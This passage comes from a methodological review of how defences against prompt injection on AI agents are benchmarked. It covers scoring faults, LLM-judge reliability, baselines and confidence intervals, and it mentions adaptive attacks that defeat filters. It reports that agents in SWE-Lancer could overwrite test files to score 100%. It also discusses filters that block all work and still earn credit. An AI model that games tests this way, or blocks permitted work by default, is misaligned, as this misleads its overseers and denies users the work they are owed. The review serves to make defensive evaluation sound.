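| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.6% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.9% | 10.8% |

The paper's summary gives 73.6% as the original figure for GPT-4o, but its detailed results list that number for an agent with a protective prompt. The paper concludes that most of the original attack success came from the benchmark itself. That conclusion holds for GPT-4o but not for Llama, which often called every available tool and so probably called the attacker's too. The revised test also assumes a weaker attacker, who can add a tool to the catalogue but can't force it into the agent's selection.

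The tools in Agent Security Bench return fixed responses regardless of their arguments, and the scorer checks only that the agent called the required tools, in any order. Llama's behavior was therefore enough for a benign utility score of 100%. A safety tool that corrupted the arguments of every call would not change this score.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues criticised InjecAgent for not measuring task completion and for including attacks that a reasonable reader might take for part of the task, such as a request to give an emergency vehicle priority at certain junctions. A filter that leaves such a request in place scores worse, though it may have judged correctly. The benchmark's "enhanced" attacks succeeded more often than its basic ones against Llama (93.0% versus 69.3%) but less often against GPT-4o (3.8% versus 8.3%).

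They recommend replacing InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench with the repaired AgentDojo for security evaluations. A developer who cites a score from any of the three benchmarks should at least state which version produced it.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned lessons from faults like these into a general checklist. They drew on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist has three parts:

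- Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Evaluators should clear all data from earlier tasks, keep the correct answers out of the agent's reach, and show that a reference program can solve each task.
- Outcome validity means that the harness records a success if and only if the agent succeeded. A check of the final environment should accept every correct result and also detect changes the agent should not have made.
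- Benchmark reporting covers open data and code, known flaws and their estimated effect, statistical uncertainty, and comparison with suitable baselines.

A well-known example comes from tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The test software counts these tasks as successes if the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returned empty responses therefore scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

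The same fault would inflate the score of an overcautious safety tool. A filter that blocked every action would still have a benign utility of 38% on tau-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks, since 6% of the retail tasks are impossible. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues added an injection detector to a GPT-4o agent on tau-bench, benign utility fell from 52% to 7%. They don't say which section they used, but if it was retail, nearly all of the remaining 7% may have been credit for inaction.

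Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, agents could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving any task. CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the database never ran it. This rule raised scores by about 33 points. Like the name-only rule in the "Silent Failures" audit, it detected a sign of the attack without checking its effect.

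Faults can also lower scores. In OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer, changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 browser tasks. This lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

Zhu and colleagues chose popular benchmarks that covered a range of abilities, so these counts do not show how common faults are among agent benchmarks in general. The checklist also gives every item the same weight, so a benchmark with one disastrous fault can score better than one with several minor ones. The audited benchmarks mainly measure what agents can do, so a safety evaluator has to add checks specific to attacks, such as whether the agent read the injection.

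### Tools that do not do what they report

Even a correct scoring rule can give a wrong verdict if the simulated tools are faulty. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared tools with the descriptions that agents receive. They listed the conditions and effects given in each tool's description. In three of their four benchmarks, a program then called each tool and compared the environment's state before and after the call. The researchers confirmed each fault by reading the code.

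The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which simulates an electronic health record. When an agent tries to change a record, for example to order a test, the test software replies that the request succeeded but changes nothing. The MedAgentBench paper discloses this simplification, but the agent is not told. The scorer relies on the success message and the content of the request, and never checks the record. The published success rates on these tasks, which ranged from 0% to 71% across 12 models, therefore measure whether agents wrote correct requests.

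Bellibatlu and colleagues found that at least 5 of the 25 AgentDojo tools that change the environment behave differently from their descriptions. One tool can make a scheduled payment recurring but can't make it stop recurring, and it reports an update either way. Another marks a calendar event as cancelled but leaves it in listings that should omit it. An agent that checked its work might cancel the event again, and a monitor might wrongly flag the repetition as suspicious.

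There is no evidence that these faults changed a published AgentDojo score. In the banking environment, the scoring code for 3 of the 16 user tasks reads, or may read, the data affected by the payment fault. A car rental tool in the travel environment discards the end time of a booking, but none of the benchmark's tasks uses it.

The true number of faulty tools may be higher, because the automated checker detected only 11 of the 51 faults that Bellibatlu and colleagues planted in real tools. In most of the misses they could classify, they had written a relevant condition, but no test call triggered the fault.

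### Checking LLM judges against people

Evaluators have to compare an LLM judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of runs, because reading code cannot show whether the verdicts are correct. Zhu and colleagues ask for such evidence in their checklist.

*MM-ToolSandbox* (2026) compared its judge's verdicts with expert labels on 100 randomly drawn runs, 20 from each of five agent configurations. Three experts labelled every run without seeing the judge's verdicts. They received the same instructions, completion criteria and records of database changes as the judge. If the experts had seen more, the judge might have disagreed with them because it lacked information, not because it judged poorly.

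People also disagree with each other, which limits what a judge's agreement with them can show. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators decided whether an agent had respected its authority and safety boundaries in 160 runs. The two annotators agreed in 80.0% of runs, and the judge agreed with individual annotators about as often (78.1%). Even on the runs where both annotators agreed, the judge matched them only 85.2% of the time.

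More specific criteria may increase agreement between annotators. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), annotators applied a safety criterion written for each case, and two of them agreed on 210 of 216 runs (97%). The runs differed from those in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap in agreement.

The measure of agreement also matters. Suppose attacks succeed in 5% of runs. A judge that always answers "attack failed" agrees with people 95% of the time without detecting a single attack. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

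κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A judge that agrees with people no more often than chance has a kappa of 0, and a perfect judge has a kappa of 1. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends chance-corrected measures for this reason. In *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, the judge and people agreed on whether the attack had succeeded with a kappa of 0.905 over 200 cases. Kappa among the people themselves was only 0.775. A label that combines several people's answers is usually more stable than any one person's answer, so the higher kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the judge was better than a person.

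A lenient definition of agreement can make a judge look better than it is. *AgentBoundary* (2026) uses scores from 0 to 3 and counts two scores as agreeing if they differ by at most one point. The judge agreed with people on 91.0% of helpfulness scores and 96.7% of scores for risky tool calls by this rule, but two people choosing scores at random would agree 62.5% of the time. People who scored the same item for helpfulness agreed 68.2% of the time by the same rule and gave exactly the same score 49.6% of the time. The judge's 91.0% is hard to interpret when people disagree this often. People's scores for risky tool calls matched exactly in 91.5% of cases, so the comparison on risk is more meaningful.

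A judge's reliability also varies with the type of verdict. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for groups of cooperating agents, compared a judge with human labels on 140 runs. The average F1 was 89%, with 100% on prompt injections and 75% on attacks using agents that contradict each other. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, judges agreed well with people on file access and damage to the environment, but less well on whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required combining many actions from a long log. A good overall score therefore does little to support a safety claim that depends on the judge's weakest category.

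Some evaluators check one judge against another, which takes less work but is much less informative. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When all the other judges got a response wrong, the remaining judge usually did too. Averaging the judges' scores did not solve the problem.

To support a claim about a safety tool, evaluators need the judge's false-alarm rate and miss rate, both with the tool on and with it off. Measuring these rates takes more labels than most studies collect. If attacks succeed in 5% of runs, a random sample of 200 contains about ten successes. If the judge detects eight of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 49% to 94%. Labelling extra runs that the judge marked as successful attacks helps to measure false alarms, but evaluators can find the attacks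 it missed only by labelling runs it marked as failed.

An LLM judge is often best used only where a simple program can't decide. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) scores 50 of its 300 tasks by checking whether the agent clicked inside the area of a malicious pop-up. It uses an LLM judge for the other 250, and the researchers compared the judge with expert labels on every task for two agents.

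### What an audit can establish

A fault in the code may have had no effect on a particular score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, separate three findings that an audit can make: the benchmark offered a shortcut, the agent used it, and the agent received credit for the result. Where a comparison is possible, they measure the effect as

G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

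The researchers applied this method to 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks. G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 in the pairs they could compare. A perfect solution to a task earns 1.0. An LLM judge proposed the findings, and the researchers accepted one only if its citations matched the records of the run.

tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, shows why these distinctions matter. One of its tools should refuse to add mobile data to a suspended phone line, but a programmer had disabled the check. Bellibatlu and colleagues replayed five of the benchmark's reference solutions that used this tool, and no verdict depended on the fault. They then constructed 1,120 runs in which the agent did add data to a suspended line. The harness passed all of them with the faulty tool and failed all of them with the repaired one. The fault can therefore reverse a verdict, but nobody knows how often it has done so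 in real evaluations.

Audits provide the strongest evidence when they change only one thing, as in the rescoring of 258 identical runs. Even then, the size of the error applies only to the agents and test cases audited. The repair to Agent Security Bench lowered the ASR by 58 points for GPT-4o and by 10 for Llama, so no single correction can fix the scores already published for other models.

An audit that finds no faults is weaker evidence than one that finds a fault, because auditors miss things. Reading code also won't reveal problems that appear only when evaluators rerun a test under different settings, such as a new order of tools. Even if a harness delivers and scores every attack correctly, the attacks may be too weak to challenge the safety tool.

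To audit a safety tool's published score, auditors need the test cases, the scoring code and the full record of each run, with and without the tool. If the developer releases only the code, auditors may be able to show that the harness was faulty, but they can't determine how far off the reported score was.

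## Comparison with baselines

Even a correctly scored ASR of 2% means little unless readers know what a baseline scores on the same cases. Each type of baseline tests a different explanation for a low ASR, such as that the model would have resisted the attacks without the safety tool, or that the tool stopped the agent from working.

### What each baseline isolates

Testing the agent without a safety tool shows how many attacks the model resists on its own. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed research on jailbreaking and reran some of the defences, argue that the ASR with a safety tool can mislead when reported alone, because recent models already refuse many harmful requests. They would judge a tool by what it adds to the model's own resistance. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) compares its safety tool with eight rivals on six benchmarks, including OverThink, whose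 attacks make a model waste effort on irrelevant reasoning. For an agent built on Grok-4.3, the ASR on OverThink was 0% without a tool and 0% with each of the nine tools. For one built on GPT-5.6 Terra, it was 34.5% without a tool and between 0% and 37% with one, depending on the tool.

A tool that blocks everything has an ASR of zero and completes no tasks, except those that a benchmark counts as completed when the agent does nothing. The injection detector with a benign utility of only 7% on tau-bench had an ASR of 0% there. The filter by Bhagwatkar and colleagues had the same ASR and a benign utility of 59%, so the detector was close to blocking everything.

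Aborting runs at random is a slightly harder baseline to beat, and evaluators can calculate its score without running anything. In one set of AgentDojo runs by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the detector lowered benign utility from 83% to 41% and ASR from 34% to 14%. A tool that aborted 51% of runs at random would have had the same benign utility and an ASR of about 17%. In the Slack environment, the detector's ASR was 30%, worse than the 16% that random aborts would have given.

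Comparing a complex tool with a simple prompt or filter shows whether the complexity is needed. One baseline that Kachuee and colleagues ran was a prompt that marks untrusted text with special symbols. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 27.1% to 9.0% and beat three specialised guard models on both ASR and benign utility. With Grok-4.3, it only cut the ASR from 30.9% to 26.2%. Developers therefore have to rerun even simple baselines on each agent model.

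Any claim to improve on existing tools requires a comparison with the strongest published rival, and which rival is strongest depends on the attack. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) compares its tool, SED, with four others. Llama Guard 3, which classifies harmful content in chats, cut the attack success rate for direct harmful requests from 26% to 3%, but barely changed the rate for AgentDojo's injections (49.3%, against 49.0% without protection). DRIFT, a tool designed for injections, cut the AgentDojo rate to 3.7%. SED cut it to 0.4%, which is impressive compared with DRIFT's result but would show very little if Llama Guard were the only comparison.

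An ablation removes parts of a tool to show which of them produce the result. SED recalls attacks that succeeded earlier, turns them into written rules, and arranges the rules in a hierarchy. On RedCode, a benchmark of risky code execution, the unprotected agent's attack success rate was 95.6%. Recalling past attacks lowered it to 25.6%, adding the written rules lowered it to 13.7%, and adding the hierarchy lowered it to 11.3%. Recalling past attacks, the simplest part, therefore accounts for 83% of the improvement.

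The order in which researchers add the parts of a safety tool affects how much each part appears to help. MAS-Guard combines local filters with checks against a policy for the whole application, and a language model does most of the policy checking. The policy checks lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) by about 5 points on their own, but by less than 3 points when added to the local filters.

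Le and colleagues also tested whether having an extra language model watch the agent could explain SED's results. They ran a rival tool, GuardAgent, on the same model as the agent, and its ASR on AgentDojo was 12.6%. This is only a partial control because, unlike SED, GuardAgent checks one action at a time and uses fixed rules.

### The AgentDojo comparison

Bhagwatkar and colleagues' main results table covers AgentDojo with agents built on GPT-4o. It includes every type of baseline except a tool that blocks everything and one that aborts runs at random. An asterisk marks figures they copied from the rivals' own papers.

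| Safety tool | Benign utility (%) | Utility under attack (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02 | 50.01 | 57.69 |
| Special marks around tool results | 71.66 | 55.64 | 41.65 |
| Repeated user request | 85.53 | 67.25 | 27.82 |
| Injection detector | 41.49 | 21.14 | 7.95 |
| Tool filter | 73.13 | 56.28 | 6.84 |
| MELON* | 68.04 | 32.91 | 0.95 |
| MELON-Aug* | 76.29 | 52.46 | 1.27 |
| PromptArmor* | not given | 68.68 | 0.47 |
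| CaMeL* | 53.60 | 54.50 | 0.00 |
| Minimizer | 70.01 | 50.03 | 18.15 |
| Sanitizer | 74.09 | 69.15 | 0.00 |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.41 | 58.59 | 0.00 |

The last three rows cover the researchers' own two filters, used alone and together. The Minimizer cleans the agent's tool calls, and the Sanitizer, a language model with a short prompt, cleans the tool results.

According to this table, the Sanitizer stops every attack and lowers benign utility by 9 points. CaMeL, a much more complex system, also stops every attack, but its benign utility is 20 points lower than the Sanitizer's. If both figures are right, CaMeL's added complexity has no benefit on this benchmark.

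Adding the Minimizer to the Sanitizer lowers benign utility by another 16 points. In one travel task, the Minimizer replaced four hotel names in the agent's call with the names of four famous hotels the agent had not asked about. The Sanitizer alone already had an attack success rate of zero, so this ablation could not have shown any security benefit the Minimizer might have.

Comparison with an unprotected baseline can also reveal reductions in an agent's performance that an analysis of individual errors misses. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the Sanitizer never mistook a clean tool result for an attack. They found nine tasks that the agent completed less often with the Sanitizer in at least two of three runs, and attributed seven of these to mistakes by the agent. Yet in the runs reported in their appendix, the agent completed 92% of Slack tasks without the Sanitizer and 60% with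 it. This large gap suggests that the Sanitizer contributed to the mistakes, even where it kept the information the agent needed.

### Copied and reproduced figures

Bhagwatkar and colleagues copied the results for CaMeL, PromptArmor and both versions of MELON because they could not fully reproduce them. On their project page, they call these baselines "non-reproducible". That claim is too strong, because a failed reproduction can also result from an undocumented setting, a change in the model or a mistake by the team attempting it.

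Copying the scores weakens the comparison with CaMeL most. CaMeL's 53.60% may come from a different version of GPT-4o or AgentDojo, and the table doesn't give the unprotected agent's score from the same experiment, so readers can't tell how much CaMeL itself reduced utility. PromptArmor and the Sanitizer are within half a point of each other on both ASR and utility under attack, which is too close to rank them across separate experiments. MELON-Aug's 2-point lead over the Sanitizer in benign utility is equally uncertain. The speed comparison is sounder because the researchers timed CaMeL themselves on two of the four environments, where the Sanitizer took 40% as long.

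Some rows without an asterisk also seem to come from earlier work. For four defenses (the special marks, the repeated request, the detector and the tool filter), utility under attack matches the results released with AgentDojo in 2024 to two decimal places. Those results were for an earlier version of GPT-4o and a smaller set of attack cases. In the 2024 release, repeating the user's request raised benign utility by 17 points, from 69% for the unprotected agent to 85.53%. Compared with the newer baseline of 83.02%, the gain appears to be 2.5 points.

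The unprotected agent's ASR of 57.69% is also doubtful. The 2024 release lists two different rates for the same attack on GPT-4o, 47.7% and 57.7%. The higher rate is slightly above the rate for choosing the best of four attacks in each case. That is impossible because this attack was one of the four, so the 57.7% is probably an error that later work repeated.

The appendix by Bhagwatkar and colleagues allows a better comparison. It reports their own runs of seven of the twelve configurations, all with the same version of GPT-4o and the same attack:

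| Safety tool | ASR, main table (%) | ASR, own runs (%) | Benign utility, main table (%) | Benign utility, own runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.69 | 34.22 | 83.02 | 83.02 |
| Special marks | 41.65 | 18.99 | 71.66 | 73.99 |
| Repeated user request | 27.82 | 23.72 | 85.53 | 81.53 |
| Injection detector | 7.95 | 14.00 | 41.49 | 40.54 |
| Minimizer | 18.15 | 13.39 | 70.01 | 70.01 |
| Sanitizer | 0.00 | 0.01 | 74.09 | 67.68 |
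| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 0.00 | 0.16 | 58.41 | 58.41 |

The Sanitizer still stops nearly every attack, so the main security finding holds. It now reduces benign utility by 15 points instead of 9, and its lead over CaMeL's copied figure falls from 20 points to 14. The special marks now have a lower ASR than the repeated request, which reverses their order in the main table. The two tables also use different attacks, which may explain some of the changes in ASR but not those in benign utility.

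Averaging is another source of mismatch. The appendix gives each of the four environments equal weight. If all 949 attack cases counted equally, the unprotected agent's ASR would be about 23% instead of 34%, because the workspace environment has the most cases and the lowest ASR.

### When a simple method nearly saturates a benchmark

Once a simple filter has brought the attack success rate (ASR) to zero, no later tool can show better security on that benchmark. The filter may be very good, or the attacks may be too easy to stop.

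There is evidence that the Sanitizer is a good filter. Its prompt was the same for every benchmark and agent model, and the attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo stayed below 1% with all four agent models. With GPT-4o, the results correspond to one successful attack in 2,847 runs. The ASR also stayed below 1% when either of two other language models served as the Sanitizer.

There is also evidence that AgentDojo's attacks are weak. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked the Sanitizer and PromptArmor in the Slack environment, first with a standard AgentDojo attack and then with stronger ones, some of which they revised in response to each tool. The standard attack succeeded 0% of the time against the Sanitizer and about 8% against PromptArmor. Adding the stronger attacks raised the total success rates to 30% and 76%. The Sanitizer was therefore much better than PromptArmor, but the standard attack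 alone did not reveal the size of the difference or the Sanitizer's own weaknesses.

The researchers claim "perfect security" on all four benchmarks in their abstract, but the Sanitizer's attack success rate (ASR) on Agent Security Bench was 16.3%. They attribute this to the benchmark counting calls to harmless attacker tools as successful attacks. On their revised version of the benchmark, the Sanitizer lowered the ASR from 9.3% to 2.6%.

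A developer whose new tool has an attack success rate (ASR) near zero on AgentDojo should report the Sanitizer's result on the same agent, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend. Le and colleagues compared SED with four rivals, but not with this filter or a simple protective prompt. SED's ASR on AgentDojo was 0.42%, or about four successes in 949 cases, but a much simpler filter might have done as well. A new tool can still do better on utility when the ASR cannot fall further. The agent's benign utility was 89.7% both with SED and without protection.

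### Conditions of a fair comparison

A fair comparison changes the safety tool and keeps everything else the same:

- All tools protect the same version of the same agent model.
- They face the same attacks, with the same number of attempts, on the same version of the benchmark, and the evaluators average the results in the same way.
- Each rival runs from its official code with the settings its developers recommend.
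- The evaluators put as much effort into tuning the rivals as into tuning their own tool.
- Nobody tunes any tool on the test cases.

Le and colleagues document the third condition well. They ran each rival's official release and calibrated it using its developers' procedure. Official settings can still suit one agent model better than another. ACI-Sentinel is a filter from the researchers who built the ACIArena benchmark. When Kachuee and colleagues ran it on that benchmark, it lowered the ASR from 58.1% to 39.5% with Grok-4.3, but only from 24.0% to 22.5% with GPT-5.6 Terra. A poor result like the second may mean the rival doesn't suit the model, or that the evaluators set it up wrongly. Evaluators can check for a faulty set-up by first reproducing the rival's published result under its original conditions.

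Equal tuning is harder to achieve. Kachuee and colleagues used an automated procedure to improve MAS-Guard's prompts on 2,200 samples from five benchmarks, and kept these samples separate from the test cases. They also had a coding agent write policies for each public test benchmark, based on its documentation and on development samples outside the test set. This follows the rule against tuning on test cases, but the policies give MAS-Guard information about what each application should allow, which a general prompt with special marks lacks.

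The MAS-Guard ablation shows how much application-specific policies may affect a comparison. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 4.8% for the full MAS-Guard and 8.2% for FIDES, the rival with the lowest ASR. MAS-Guard's local filters, which need no application policy, had an ASR of 7.8% alone. Most of the lead over FIDES therefore depends on the application policies. A developer could test whether the design or the extra information is responsible by giving the same policies to a rival that can use them.

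Tuning can also differ between benchmarks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues criticise PromptArmor for using a different system prompt for each, which makes its results a poor guide to how it would perform on an unfamiliar application.

A tool that learns during the test needs its own control. SED starts each benchmark with an empty memory and adds a rule whenever an LLM judge decides that an attack has succeeded. It therefore gains experience of the test's attacks, while the tools it is compared with stay fixed. This isn't ordinary tuning on test cases, because SED never sees the correct verdicts and each rule can affect only later cases. Le and colleagues partly address the difference by freezing SED's memory after 100 cases in one experiment. The ASR was 23.4% without protection, 13.4% with the frozen memory and 9.4% when SED kept learning. The frozen version is fairer to compare with fixed tools,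 provided that evaluators score all of them only on cases after the freeze.

### A smaller set of baselines

Developers can reasonably object that running every rival costs too much. Kachuee and colleagues tested ten configurations, including the unprotected agent, on three agent models and 8,465 cases, for a total of about 254,000 runs. Getting other people's code to work can be a bigger obstacle than paying for the model. In 2024, one pass through AgentDojo's original 629 attack cases cost about $35 with GPT-4o. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce four rivals.

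A smaller comparison can still rule out the main alternative explanations. It needs one agent model and a benchmark on which many attacks succeed against the unprotected agent. The developer runs five configurations: the unprotected agent, the best cheap prompt or filter, the strongest rival tool designed for the same threat model, the full tool, and the tool without its most complex part. On the current AgentDojo, one pass through all attack cases and user tasks would take about 5,200 runs, or 2% of the number in the MAS-Guard study. Including the tool that blocks everything adds almost nothing to the cost, because the harness doesn't need to call a model to score an agent that does nothing.

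If the rival tool is too slow for the full benchmark, the developer can run every configuration on the same random sample of cases. If the rival won't run, the developer can quote its published result together with the unprotected agent's score from the same paper, but shouldn't claim to have beaten it. A developer who claims only that a tool reduces successful attacks on one particular agent can leave out the rival. The developer still needs to test the unprotected agent and the simple baseline, since a buyer could choose either of them instead.

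## Repeated runs and statistical uncertainty

Even in a fair comparison, part of the gap between two attack success rates is due to chance. The same attack on the same agent can fail in one run and succeed in the next, and a different set of test cases would have produced different scores. Statistical methods can estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce, but only for the sources of random variation present in the evaluator's data.

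### Five sources of variation

The first is the choice of cases, since a benchmark's designers write only a few of the many cases they could have written.

Language models also pick their words partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. Results vary even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely next word. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) attribute this to technical causes such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the provider's servers are.

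A provider may also change the model it serves under the same name. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by recording the model name the provider returned with every call. Their harness would have stopped the experiment if the name had changed.

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same transcript. Finally, when a language model writes the attacks, it writes different ones each time. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 496 tasks, used both LLM judges and a model that revised some attacks after seeing how the agent responded, so its scores contain all five kinds of variation.

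| Source of variation | Does rerunning the same cases reveal it? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of cases | No | Compare results across user tasks and attacker goals |
| Randomness in the agent's model | Yes | Run each case several times |
| Changes by the provider | Only if the reruns are far enough apart | Record model versions and repeat some cases weeks later |
| Randomness in an LLM judge | Yes, but mixed with the agent's | Judge the same saved transcripts again |
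| Attack generation | Only if the harness writes new attacks | Compare several separately written sets |

Reruns also can't reveal an error that is the same every time. If a judge always misses one kind of attack, ten runs will give similar but wrong ASRs.

### Standard errors and the Wilson interval

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's cases as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of similar cases. If a share p of n independent attack cases succeed, the standard error, which measures how far p typically falls from the rate in that population, is

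SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed success rate, p. In the *CT0* tests, 16 of 64 attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded, so p is 25%. The standard error is 5.4 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 14% to 36%.

This formula applies only to yes-or-no verdicts. Li and colleagues' judges give scores anywhere between 0 and 1. For such scores, the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the yes-or-no formula for scores of this kind, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

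The formula also fails when no attack succeeds. With p = 0 the standard error is zero, as if the evaluator had proved that attacks never work. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

When p = 0, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to z² ÷ (n + z²). For no successes in 43 cases, the upper limit is 3.84 ÷ 46.84, or 8.2%.

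*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* reports that one of 43 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent on GPT-5.6 Terra, and none succeeded when a safety tool limited which software tools the agent could use. The Wilson intervals for the attack success rate are 0.4% to 12.1% without the safety tool and 0% to 8.2% with it. These intervals largely overlap, so the test provides very little evidence about whether the safety tool helped.

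An evaluator needs 381 independent cases with no successes to bring the upper limit below 1%, and more than 3,800 to bring it below 0.1%.

### Crossed cases and clustered errors

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Agent benchmarks often break this assumption by pairing every user task with every attacker goal. AgentDojo's banking environment has 144 cases, which combine 16 user tasks with nine attacker goals. If an agent readily follows one of the nine goals, it will probably do so in many of the 16 cases that contain it. The verdicts are therefore correlated, and the 144 cases provide less information than 144 unrelated ones would.

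Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. The evaluator sorts the cases into groups, called clusters, and adds a term for the resemblance between cases in the same cluster. If s is the score on one case and s̄ is the average score,

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs of different cases i and j in the same cluster

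If cases in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and nearly doubled it on a mathematics test with each question in ten languages.

When cases come in clusters of m and verdicts within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The 144 banking cases form nine clusters of 16, one for each attacker goal. If ρ were 0.3 within these clusters, the factor would be 2.3, and the 144 cases would give about as much precision as 26 independent ones. Adding user tasks could never raise that number above 30, so the benchmark's designers would have to write more attacker goals to exceed it.

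When a benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal, cases also share user tasks, and Miller's formula handles only one grouping. Economists use a two-way version that adds the squared standard errors clustered by user task and by attacker goal, then subtracts the squared unclustered standard error to avoid double counting. With only nine goals, even this version gives a rough standard error that is often too small.

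Repeated runs of the same task also form clusters. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 35 tasks, first with the agent working alone and then with a simulated user taking part. The attack success rate rose from 26.9% to 41.1%. The paper uses Fisher's exact test to compare the two rates, which treats the 1,960 runs in each setting as independent. The standard error of the difference is 1.5 percentage points on that assumption, but about 6 points if runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.3.

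The increase is probably still real, partly because both settings used the same tasks, but it is much less certain than 1,960 runs would suggest. It also varied greatly between types of task, with the ASR rising by 59 points in one of the eight task groups and by about 20 in two others.

### Comparing two systems on the same cases

Evaluators usually run the protected and unprotected agents on the same cases, which lets them compare verdicts case by case. Some attacks are easy and some are hard for both agents, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one verdict from the other. The standard error of the difference is

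SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. Miller calls the reduction "free" because it requires no extra runs.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the usual paired test is McNemar's, published in 1947. It ignores every case in which the agents with and without the safety tool had the same verdict. Let b be the number of attacks that succeeded only without the tool, and c the number that succeeded only with it. Because of randomness between runs, c can be above zero even if the tool never makes an attack easier. If the tool has no effect, each of these b + c cases is equally likely to count toward b or c. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

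McNemar's test can give a significant or non-significant result for the same pair of attack success rates, depending on how many cases changed in each direction. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents using skills (packages of instructions and files for particular jobs) that an attacker has tampered with. In 60 cases, written safety guidance reduced successful attacks on one agent from 25 to 18. An unpaired test on these totals gives a p-value of 0.18. If the guidance stopped seven attacks and let no new ones through, McNemar's test gives 0.016, below the usual threshold of 0.05. If it stopped 12 and let five new ones through, the p-value is 0.14. Developers should therefore publish the number of attacks stopped and the number newly let through, or preferably the verdict for every case.

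McNemar's test also sets a minimum number of successful attacks. If all the differing verdicts favour the safety tool, five of them give a p-value of 0.0625 and six give 0.031. With one run per case, no tool can show a significant improvement at the 0.05 level when fewer than six attacks succeed against the unprotected agent. The unprotected agent in *GRAD* followed only one attack in 70 runs, which is too few for a comparison to detect an improvement.

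McNemar's test treats cases as independent. For crossed cases, evaluators can instead calculate the difference in verdicts for each case and apply the clustered formula to those differences.

Testing several tools also raises the chance of a false positive. If nine useless tools each have a 5% chance of appearing to work, and the tests are independent, there is a 37% chance that at least one will. The Holm-Bonferroni correction keeps the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5%. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

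With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. Only the tool with a p-value of 0.01 passes, because 0.03 exceeds 0.025 and the procedure stops there. Shaw applied this correction to the comparisons in *Silent Failures*, and none of the safety tools made a significant difference for GPT-5.6 Terra.

### How many cases a comparison needs

A non-significant result can mean that a tool doesn't work or that the test was too small. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size, and evaluators usually aim for 80%. For two separate groups of cases with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is roughly

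n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 60% to 35%, this formula gives 59 attack cases per condition, and a slightly more exact version gives the 62 that Shaw reports. The benchmark had only 43, so Shaw treats the lack of significant differences as a sign of low power, not as evidence that the tools have no effect.

The number rises steeply as attacks become rarer:

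| ASR without the tool | ASR with the tool | Attack cases needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 62 |
| 20% | 10% | 199 |
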